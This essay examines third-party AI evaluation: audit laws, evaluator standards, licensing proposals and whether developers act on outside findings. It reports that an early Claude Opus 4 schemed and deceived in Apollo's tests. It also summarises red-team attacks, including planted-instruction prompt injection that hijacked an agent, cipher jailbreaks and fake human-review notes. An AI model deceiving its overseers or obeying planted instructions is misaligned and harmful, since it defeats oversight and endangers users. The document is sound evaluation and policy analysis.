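| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Other employers | 400 of 800 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 1.00 |
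| All employers together | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.92 |

A careless auditor could report 0.92 without looking at the employers separately and asking why the first one differs. Even a careful audit doesn't have to look at age, because the law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so the supermarket's hiring tool could pass every required calculation while turning away older applicants.

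The rules partly define independence. Auditors do not qualify if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool, if they work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or if they have a financial interest in either. But the rules set no qualifications for auditors, and the city keeps no list of approved ones. For *Auditing Work*, published in 2024, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. They found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and identified four roles that auditors had taken on. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed.

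*Null Compliance*, also published in 2024 by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices for candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, used no automated tool, or decided that their tool fell outside the law's definition. Outsiders can't tell which, because employers have a great deal of discretion in deciding whether the definition covers their tool.

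In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published a review of how New York City enforces its audit requirement. The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of those might turn out to be lawful, but the gap suggests that officials who oversee audits need technical skill as much as the auditors do.

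According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the New York law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A wider definition would cover more employers, but they could still hire an auditor who pools the data carelessly.

### A standard written by evaluators

Evaluators of frontier models have tried to regulate themselves. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published the standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on December 4, 2025. The standard comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their results. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it, explains how it meets the standard's main requirements.

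| What AEF-1 requires | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Tests a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release, asks for another without safeguards, and says publicly if its access was inadequate |
| Few conflicts of interest | Discloses whether it was paid, refuses any payment that depends on the results, and lets no developer control its work |
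| Freedom of analysis | Chooses its own methods and controls the interpretation and wording of its reports, which developers see in advance so that they can identify confidential information |
| Transparent methods and results | Publishes its tests, tools, settings and results, and says which versions it had and for how long |
| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property, but lets no developer remove a result because it is unfavourable |

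SecureBio also says whether anything it withheld materially affects its conclusions. METR has published the checklist with its assessments, and Transluce with its study of mental-health conversations.

These requirements deal mainly with the conditions for an evaluation, so an evaluator could meet all of them and still write poor test questions. SecureBio has added some practices that bear more directly on quality. For example, it keeps some test tasks entirely private and regularly compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the tasks it shares. If a model solved 80% of the shared tasks and only 50% of equally difficult private ones, its developer might have trained it on the shared tasks. SecureBio also gives developers summary scores instead of results for each task, so that they cannot train a model to pass particular tasks, and it publishes corrections when it finds mistakes.

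AEF-1 allows for different approaches to payment. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should generally charge a fair market price, as people in established industries do. Apollo refuses grants and investments from the organisations it evaluates, and employees with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it. METR and Transluce prefer to take no payment for evaluations.

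### Gaps in the conflict-of-interest rules

Evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist themselves, so a badly worded question can leave a conflict of interest undisclosed. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, gives several examples, including a question about whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. An evaluator can truthfully answer no even if a staff member left the developer last month or hopes to join it next month.

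Bak-Coleman found that one contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies, had recently left OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention this. He also found that METR's November assessment of Anthropic involved an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures as evidence of the job talks, so METR doesn't seem to have hidden them. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, and a conscientious evaluator would count a possible job as one. But the checklist is meant to help readers who can't rely on every evaluator being conscientious.

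Medicine and academic publishing have dealt with the same problem for decades. The journal PNAS, for example, tells authors to declare competing interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper. AEF-1 could easily adopt a similar period. A ban on anyone with a recent tie would be harder to apply because few people have the necessary skills, and many of them learned those skills at AI companies. Disclosure seems enough for a job that ended two years ago, but someone negotiating a salary with the company should leave the evaluation because they have something to lose from an unfavourable report.

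AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but has no matching rule for the company's competitors. This might matter for Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar it from the work. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The panels of American heart specialists that write treatment guidelines have a stricter rule. A member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

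Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), looks at who wrote the standard. The forum has twelve member organisations. Many depend on the same donors, often people concerned about existential risk from AI, and some staff move between these organisations and AI companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology is one of the exceptions. These ties are a good reason for an outside body to review the standard, especially since Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The ties don't make the standard wrong, though, and people who had never evaluated a frontier model would probably have written a worse one.

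Standards that evaluators set for themselves can't bind developers. An evaluator can disclose that it had only a week with a model, but it can't make the developer allow a month or stop the developer from choosing someone more lenient next time. Legislators who want to change that have mostly turned to licensing.

### How licensing evaluators would work

Independent verification organisations (IVOs), the evaluators that the proposed levy would fund, would need a licence or designation from the state or an institution acting for it. Supporters see IVOs as a way to get skilled testing without governments having to hire all the testers. Kalkar and colleagues describe a fuller version of this system than any state has enacted, and divide the work so that no organisation judges its own performance.

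Legislators would first decide which uses need checking. The same language model might sort job applications for one customer and draft emails for another, and only the first use might need an IVO. A designation body would then approve organisations that are fit to do particular kinds of checking, so an organisation that is good at evaluating AI tutors in schools would not automatically be approved for cybersecurity work.

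To evaluate the supermarket's hiring tool, the IVO would write a plan that names the version of the tool, its intended use, the people it affects and the evidence required. If the seller refused to hand over some of that evidence, it would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority would settle any dispute. The IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Otherwise, a company could withhold records in the hope that the evaluator would have nothing bad to say.

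The seller could correct any problems and ask for a retest. If it disputed the findings on technical grounds, a different IVO could review them. The designation body would get the full report, and the supermarket would learn how the tool performed in its own setting without seeing the seller's trade secrets. The public would get a shorter statement of the result and its limits.

Under the proposal, a favourable finding would apply only to the version, setting and users that the IVO examined. The seller couldn't use a test on applications for warehouse jobs to advertise the tool to hospitals, or keep using the result after replacing the tool's language model.

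The designation body could test evaluators' competence with a method from forensic science. Laboratories sometimes receive test samples with known answers, mixed into ordinary casework where possible so that staff do not know which samples are tests. An AI evaluator might similarly receive a hiring tool with a planted flaw. Kalkar and colleagues propose that accredited bodies run such tests and certify individual evaluators. They also propose that the designation body review some of each IVO's work, choosing some cases at random and others because of complaints or the stakes. An IVO that repeatedly reached unsupported conclusions could lose its designation.

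A skilled evaluator can still use a method that doesn't answer the question. For example, someone could calculate New York's impact ratios correctly and learn nothing about age discrimination. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want separate institutions to test the methods, and they want IVOs to say when a question has no reliable method. They acknowledge that most of this system is missing. Nobody has agreed on criteria for certifying AI evaluators or set up the institutions to do it. For now, a designation body could check only an applicant's technical expertise, knowledge of the field where the system will be used, and written procedures.

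The proposal is stricter than AEF-1 about business ties. It would bar IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, since an evaluator that also sells fixes for the problems it identifies has an interest in what it finds. American law already bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. Kalkar and colleagues admit that ideological conflicts are much harder to detect. They cite the Center for Democracy and Technology's warning that evaluators and frontier developers' staff often share views about which AI risks matter, which could produce a "monoculture". Recusal rules that exclude people who own shares can't do much when a whole profession has overlooked the same problem.

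### What the state laws require

By October 2026, four American states had enacted laws on IVOs or AI auditors. Kalkar and colleagues compare them.

| Law | Who decides that evaluators qualify | Is evaluation compulsory? | Risks covered | Legal benefit of a good result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | No | Safety and risk, mainly of models | None listed | Enacted September 2026; designation by 2028 |
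| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register with the same agency | Registration is, for auditors | Not specified | None listed | Enacted September 2026; registration by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | The Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five IVOs | No; it is a pilot | Risks and harms under standards set by the state | "Evidentiary support" in civil cases | Enacted May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No named body; auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks | None listed | Enacted July 2026; audits from 2028 |
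| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet; a state commission will study IVOs | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Enacted April 2026 |

California has the most developed system for choosing evaluators. Under SB 813, an organisation must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods to become an IVO, but developers and deployers don't have to use one. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. The register lets customers see who offers audits and gives the state a starting point if it later wants to set qualifications, but being listed is weaker evidence of skill than passing a review.

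Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an audit every year, but its law names no body to approve the auditors. If a developer chooses its own auditor, it also makes the first judgement about whether that auditor is competent. New York City's law has the same gap. Illinois at least requires auditors to be competent as well as financially independent, so a regulator or court could later reject one with no relevant experience. By then, the developer might have used the audit to reassure the public for a year or more.

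Connecticut's pilot gives companies a reason to volunteer, because a company that passes can use the result as evidence if somebody sues it. The pilot is also aimed at AI systems in use, not only frontier models, so it could in principle cover a hiring tool.

None of these laws both creates a list of approved evaluators and requires anyone to use them. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence, which the state could revoke if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Bills before Congress would combine licensing with compulsory assessments of frontier developers. Virginia's decision to study the idea first seems reasonable, because the people it would need to staff a full system are scarce.

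### Creating a profession

Britain plans to develop professional standards for the people who assess AI systems before it regulates the organisations that provide assessments. In September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. AI assurance means assessing whether an AI system deserves trust and explaining the result to others. The government planned to convene a group of organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assurance work requires, and set out what information providers need from their clients. These could later become the basis for certifying or registering individual practitioners. The government thought it too early to accredit assurance services formally because the technical standards for judging them were still developing. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance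 methods.

A voluntary code cannot stop a bad auditor from working, but a premature licence could do more harm by giving official approval to untested methods. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, point out that few existing resources for evaluating AI cover both how an organisation built and deployed a system and what happened as a result. A licensing exam based on such resources might certify people who can inspect a company's paperwork but do not know how to find out whether its product harms anyone.

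The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has interviewed people in the field about turning AI assurance into a profession. A 2025 study of the subject by Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, which Kalkar and colleagues draw on, found that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with frontier developers' staff and contractors. Training in professional ethics, like that in medicine, law or banking, could help evaluators resist pressure from clients, but it would not by itself widen the pool.

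Strict entry requirements might narrow the range of expertise among evaluators. The Hawaiʻi teachers who objected to the pineapple puzzle would probably fail a machine learning exam, while a certified engineer might see nothing wrong with the puzzle. Kalkar and colleagues would let organisations with different expertise work together under one accountable lead organisation. They also want testing teams to include local people and, for accessibility questions, people with disabilities. This seems better than making every contributor qualify, because the lead evaluator can be responsible for the sampling and statistics while the teachers judge whether a story about Maui is right.

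The European Union is still working out its requirements. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July, on what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have under the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission has since published a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The report covers models that pose systemic risk, so it won't settle who should audit an ordinary hiring tool.

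In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a single institution to accredit and fund evaluators. This would save evaluators from having to satisfy different rules in California, Connecticut and Ohio, but it would also concentrate power. If the clearinghouse favoured a particular view of AI risk, evaluators who disagreed could lose both their accreditation and their income. Kalkar and colleagues propose governing the fund separately from the body that designates evaluators, which could reduce this danger.

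### Lenient evaluators

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers who want AI audits are still learning about the pitfalls. The oldest pitfall is that a company can look for an evaluator who will approve its system.

Suppose a state approves five evaluators, and each has an 80% chance of failing a product that deserves to fail. A company that gets only one attempt has a 20% chance of an undeserved pass. If it can hire all five in secret and publish the best result, its chance of at least one pass is:

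1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

This assumes that the evaluators make their mistakes independently. If they all trained together and use the same methods, they will tend to miss the same flaws. The company would then gain less by shopping around, but an honest buyer would also learn less from a second opinion.

Supporters of IVOs can reply that a designated organisation has more to lose than an ordinary contractor because the state can revoke its designation, but this is true only if somebody checks its work. Credit rating agencies also had government designation before 2008, and it did not make them strict. The levy proposed by Kalkar and colleagues would go further by having an administrator choose the evaluator. A state that isn't ready for a levy could at least make companies register each evaluation before it starts, so that everyone could see how many attempts a company made before it passed.

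### Certificates that protect companies

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Of the features in the state laws, Connecticut's evidentiary support raises this concern most. If a rejected applicant sued the seller of a hiring tool, the seller could show the court that an approved IVO had verified the tool. Most applicants couldn't afford their own evaluation to counter it.

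The benefit does give companies a reason to seek evaluation, which is voluntary in Connecticut. A company has little reason to pay for a test that may embarrass it unless a good result is worth something. A careful company arguably also deserves some credit in court over one that tested nothing. That credit should depend on how closely the certificate matches the complaint. An IVO's finding that the tool treats men and women alike should carry no weight in a case about age, nor should a finding about a version that the seller has since replaced. If courts treat the certificate as general proof of care, the applicant will be worse off than without the law. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to state its limits, and if courts keep to those limits, the certificate will be useful evidence on some questions and irrelevant to others.

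### Catastrophes and everyday harms

Kalkar and colleagues' main complaint is that lawmakers have designed IVOs around frontier developers and catastrophic risk. A hospital that buys an AI product needs to know how the product will work on its own wards, and it can't learn this from an audit of whether the underlying model could help someone build a biological weapon. If most of the money and training goes to evaluating catastrophic risk, the field may have few people who can answer the hospital's question.

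Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including Humane Intelligence and Civitaas Insights. Two also organise a project that tests AI under real-world conditions, the kind of work they want more laws to support. But readers don't have to trust their motives to check their description of the laws, which is mostly right. The only compulsory audits in the five laws concern catastrophic risk, though Connecticut's pilot is an exception.

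There are good reasons to begin with frontier developers. A city can often correct a faulty welfare system and repay the people it harmed, but nobody could undo a pandemic. Outsiders can test a hiring tool with paired applications, but they need the developer's help to examine an unreleased model. Respondents to a 2026 survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, thought IVOs most useful where harm would be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was too weak. They rated combining IVOs with other mechanisms at least as highly as using IVOs alone.

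Everyday systems can meet those criteria. A family that loses its home after a false fraud accusation suffers severe harm that is hard to reverse, and the accusation may come from an agency that can't explain its own software. Kalkar and colleagues propose that legislators consider how bad the worst outcome could be, how many vulnerable people a system affects, and whether those people can challenge its decisions. On that basis, a welfare system could need a compulsory evaluation before many products that are more advanced. Under current state laws, the older applicants to the supermarket would be most likely to get a relevant evaluation in Connecticut, and only if the company selling the hiring tool volunteered for one.

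## Do outside findings change what is deployed?

A product can stay on sale unchanged after a licensed evaluator publishes a serious finding about it. Companies fix some of the problems that outsiders find, and occasionally they describe the repair in detail. For most serious findings about frontier models, however, researchers looked for a specific public response and found none. Two cases outside frontier AI, an audit of facial-analysis software and a welfare model that Amsterdam abandoned, offer better evidence of what makes an organisation act.

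### The Belfer Center's count

In November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues of how companies and governments respond to outside tests. Casper and his colleagues reviewed 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

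Many findings give a company nothing to fix, such as a report that a model has become better at chemistry or that it resisted a certain attack. The researchers therefore picked out the 211 adverse findings. Each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and pointed to something that could be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own published safety frameworks, in which companies say which dangers they will watch for and what they will do about them.

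| What the study counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate public response | 25 (14%) |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 (86%) |
| Adverse findings with documented uptake in policy | 40 of 211 (19%) |
| Cases of binding action | 1 |

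Because the study uses the companies' own frameworks, they can't dismiss the result by saying that the researchers invented the standard. But these frameworks focus on severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A finding that a chatbot misquotes the news or treats an ethnic group unfairly would often fall outside them, so the study provides little evidence of how companies respond to everyday harms.

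A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation that was proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Suppose the UK AI Security Institute reported a jailbreak and the developer retrained a filter well enough to meet the proportionality requirement. This would count if the developer wrote that it retrained the filter because of the report. It would not count if the developer announced only that it had "strengthened its safeguards", although users would be just as safe.

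A friendly statement would not count either. When OpenAI and Anthropic replied to Transluce's mental-health tests, for example, neither company named anything it would change.

### The one binding action

The study's abstract does not name the single case in which a finding led to binding action. The best-known candidate from the period is a US government order of June 12, 2026, against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that an emergency export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Both that article and *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) report that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to ensure it complied.

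The government was worried about a jailbreak that let people use the models to search software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that the flaw was minor, that competing models such as GPT-5.5 had it too, and that it did not justify a commercial shutdown. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order removed two products from the market and left the same ability available elsewhere.

A senior official gave a different reason for the order, saying that the company's reaction to the government's concerns had led to the controls and that its "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). On this account, the technical finding mattered partly because it led to a dispute over the company's behavior, and a company that had handled the same flaw more tactfully might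 have kept its models online.

This may be the case the researchers counted, but that depends partly on whether an outside evaluator reported the flaw. If it is, it's a poor model for routine oversight, because customers abruptly lost access over a flaw, and the company and the government disagreed about how serious it was.

### How many fixes the count could miss

The 86% figure measures missing public responses. It doesn't show how many dangers companies ignored, because a company may fix a flaw without announcing the fix or without crediting the person who found it. The company may have good reasons to stay quiet, since describing a new filter in detail can help attackers get around it. A company being sued may also want to avoid admitting that the earlier version was unsafe.

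The result is very sensitive to how often this happens. If companies quietly fixed a share *s* of the 154 findings, the true rate of response would be:

(25 + 154*s*) / 179

| Share of the 154 findings that companies fixed without a qualifying public response | True rate of response |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| A quarter | 35% |
| Half | 57% |
| Three quarters | 78% |
| All | 100% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The study rightly concludes only that limited public evidence shows developers consistently responding in a way that others can attribute and verify. That is still a serious criticism, because a hospital or regulator deciding whether to trust a model can't rely on a fix it doesn't know about.

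The 179 findings are also an unusual sample of what outsiders discover. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, and those private results could not appear in a study of published reports. The same is true of some results from private evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI had the right to approve what its assessors published about their pre-release work on GPT-5, but that right did not cover independent tests of the released model.

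A developer can usually fix a problem most easily before release, when changes won't disrupt customers. The public record is therefore likely to omit many of the easiest fixes. It will also omit warnings that companies received privately and ignored, so adding the missing cases wouldn't necessarily make developers look better.

The company may never have received the finding. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers do not report the flaws they discover, or tell only one of several affected developers. A company should read published research about its own models, but a paper may not contain the prompts and settings engineers need to reproduce the problem. Other findings arrive too late to matter much, for instance after the company has replaced the model. A developer that has published a model's weights can improve the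 next version but can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

Some AI products have no published safety document in which the developer could report a response to outside findings. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a study, led by Leon Staufer, that indexed 30 AI agents. Developers had published a safety and evaluation document specific to the agent for only four of them, and 23 came with no data from third-party testing. An evaluator who finds a flaw in one of the 26 agents without such a document can check for a fix only by examining the product itself.

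Casper has taken a side in this debate. He is one of the many co-authors of the paper by Brundage and colleagues that calls for much more extensive auditing, and the new study recommends formal systems for response and follow-up modelled on those in other industries. A critic could easily challenge the study's counts finding by finding, most obviously by disputing the judgement of what was "proportionate". No developer seems to have done so publicly by early December, though the study had been out for less than three weeks.

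A better estimate would require retesting the models. Researchers could draw 30 of the 154 findings at random, repeat each test on the version now in use, and count how many of the problems remained. If 24 had disappeared, most of the findings met with silence would have been followed by improvement. Researchers would also need to retest comparable flaws that nobody had reported, because newer models may lose old weaknesses without anyone acting on a report. The follow-up to the audit of facial-analysis software came close to this design.

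### Repairs that developers credit to outsiders

The most detailed public accounts of repairs involve flaws found by the British and American government institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for the user. The testers found two previously unknown security flaws that seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other defences. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through instructions planted in the material it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and let the attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

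The UK institute tested the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, and the company responded with software fixes, changes in how it enforced its policies, and new training for its classifiers.

Anthropic gave a similar account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers disguised harmful requests with ciphers and inserted false notes claiming that a person had already reviewed a conversation. They also found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the company's usual detection methods. Anthropic said that it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks instead of blocking only that jailbreak. Outside testing ought to produce this kind of response, because attackers can usually vary any single trick.

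In these cases the institutes had the access and skill to show engineers exactly how an attack worked, and the company could fix the weakness without cancelling a product. Both companies also had a reason to publicise the results, since cooperating with government testers helps their reputations. The accounts show that outside findings can improve safeguards, but they come from the companies and leave out any recommendations the companies rejected.

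Credit is harder to assign when the developer was already investigating the problem. In May 2025, Anthropic published Apollo Research's finding that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying that version, even internally. Anthropic said its own tests had revealed similar problems and that later training had largely corrected them, and it released a later version. Apollo's warning may have made the fix more urgent, or Anthropic might have made the same changes without it. Anthropic could settle this by publishing a dated record of what its staff knew before Apollo reported.

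A documented repair may also fail. After the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that in its own tests the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute was unable to check how effective the final configuration was, and concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model is safe to release. That conclusion is slightly too broad, since the institute's other results are also evidence, but it is correct about the repair. The institute was the obvious choice to test the new safeguard because it had broken the earlier one, but OpenAI launched the model before it could do so.

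*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper on evaluators who work inside companies, proposes a way to make promises of this kind easier to check. The developer would publish which recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible for each, and when it expects to finish, and would then report on its progress. The evaluators could recommend deadlines and later assess whether the company had dealt with their concerns. OpenAI did part of this after the outside review of its gpt-oss tests. The paper also warns that if a company can withdraw from an assessment before publication, as METR allowed, outsiders may have no recommendation to follow up.

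Published responses would be more useful if companies said in advance what evidence would change their plans. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its o3 model. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but did not explain how it had reached that conclusion or what results would have led to a different one.

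### Gender Shades and the companies it named

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is still one of the best tests of whether publicity changes what is deployed, though its measurements of the products are now mainly of historical interest. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, with a much better balance of skin tones than the collections in common use. They then used commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, to classify each face as male or female.

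The overall error rates ranged from about 6% to 12%, but all three products were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men and misclassified between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the following year in *Actionable Auditing*. They used the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
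|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions within seven months. Their largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group for which the audit had found the most errors. Amazon's error rate for this group in 2018 was about as high as IBM's and Megvii's had been before the first audit. If the whole industry had been getting better, Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, should have improved too.

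This comparison is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so they could not tell whether either had improved. The companies also differed in size and in how much they invested in this software. The three named companies knew what kind of photographs the auditors had used, so they could have improved more on similar faces than on others. A new set of faces would have tested that. Still, even a company that wanted only to look better would have had to do engineering work, and the pattern is difficult to explain without the audit.

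The repeat test also found a higher error rate than IBM had reported for its updated software. Soon after the first audit, IBM reported that the new software misclassified about 3.5% of darker-skinned women in a similar collection of photographs, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. The two tests used different photographs and settings, so the difference does not prove that IBM was dishonest, but a customer who relied on IBM's figure would have expected about a fifth as many errors as the outside test found.

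Publicity worked here partly because the study named the companies and its finding was easy to understand. The software worked for almost every white man but failed for a third of black women. The results also gave customers a reason to prefer one product over another, and Microsoft's much lower error rate in the second test meant that its rivals could not credibly call the problem unavoidable.

Amazon, by contrast, objected that Raji and Buolamwini had tested facial analysis, which guesses characteristics such as gender, while police used facial recognition, which matches one face with another. The tasks do differ, and the error rate for one does not give the error rate for the other. But a company whose software performs poorly on darker-skinned women in the first task has good reason to check the second. In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published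 tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that many produced false matches far more often for some demographic groups than for others.

In 2019, dozens of AI researchers called on Amazon to stop selling its facial recognition software to the police. Amazon kept selling it until June 2020, when protests over a police officer's murder of George Floyd had spread across the United States. Within a few days, IBM left the market for general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it. Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely.

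The audit alone did not bring about these decisions. The research had been public for more than two years, and the protests changed what the companies stood to lose. But the protesters and their allies could point to existing measurements, which made it harder for the companies to call the danger hypothetical. The pauses also addressed a harm that greater accuracy could not fix, since a lower error rate makes facial recognition more effective for surveillance if police use it to follow peaceful demonstrators.

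### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam was building Smart Check for its own use, so it could decide not to deploy the system without having to persuade a developer. Smart Check screened new welfare applications and flagged those that officials should investigate before paying. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project together and published their account in 2025.

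The city hoped the model would treat people more consistently than caseworkers relying on their instincts. It also knew the dangers. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud, and the scandal had brought down the national government in 2021.

City officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. Its members worried about discrimination and about how the model would use applicants' personal data. They also objected to the basic idea of responding to people who needed help by calculating how suspicious they looked. Greater accuracy could not answer that last objection, because even a perfectly accurate model would have treated every applicant as a possible suspect.

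The city continued with the project but took unusual care over it. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous applications for benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate a person's ethnic background. They chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to particular characteristics, and a caseworker would still carry out any investigation.

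These precautions did not prevent bias. In tests on past cases, the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The designers responded by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each case influences the model. In a simple version, suppose past records mark 240 of 400 migrants (60%) and 240 of 600 other applicants (40%) as worth investigating. The overall rate is 48%. If each marked migrant counts as 0.8 of a case and each other marked applicant as 1.2, and the unmarked cases are adjusted to match, both groups have a rate of 48% in the training data. The model is then less likely to treat characteristics common among migrants as grounds for investigation.

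Reweighting nearly removed the difference in tests on past cases. The city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months in 2023 to see whether it was fair and selected the right applications. The bias returned in a different form, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. It also sent more people for investigation but did not prove better than the caseworkers at identifying applications with problems.

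With only 1,600 applications, some of the differences between groups could have been due to chance. The designers might have corrected the new bias, but their earlier correction had worked on past cases and failed on new ones. To try again, the city would have had to spend more on a model that offered no clear advantage and run another trial on people who depended on the outcome. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the deputy mayor responsible, ended the project.

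The city ended Smart Check because of results from its own pilot. It had earlier heard the Participation Council's objections and carried on. The journalists' investigation gave outsiders a close look at the model and its data, but it appeared about a year and a half after the decision, too late to influence it. The council's warnings did help establish what would count as failure, because a city that has promised welfare recipients that a system will not discriminate can't easily treat new evidence of discrimination as a technical detail.

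Most importantly, the city had made wider use depend on a trial that the model could fail. Amsterdam had spent roughly half a million euros, but stopping was still manageable because it had no customers for the model and no investors waiting for a launch, and caseworkers could continue as before. The return to the old process was only a partial victory for applicants, because concern about the caseworkers' own biases had been one reason for building Smart Check.

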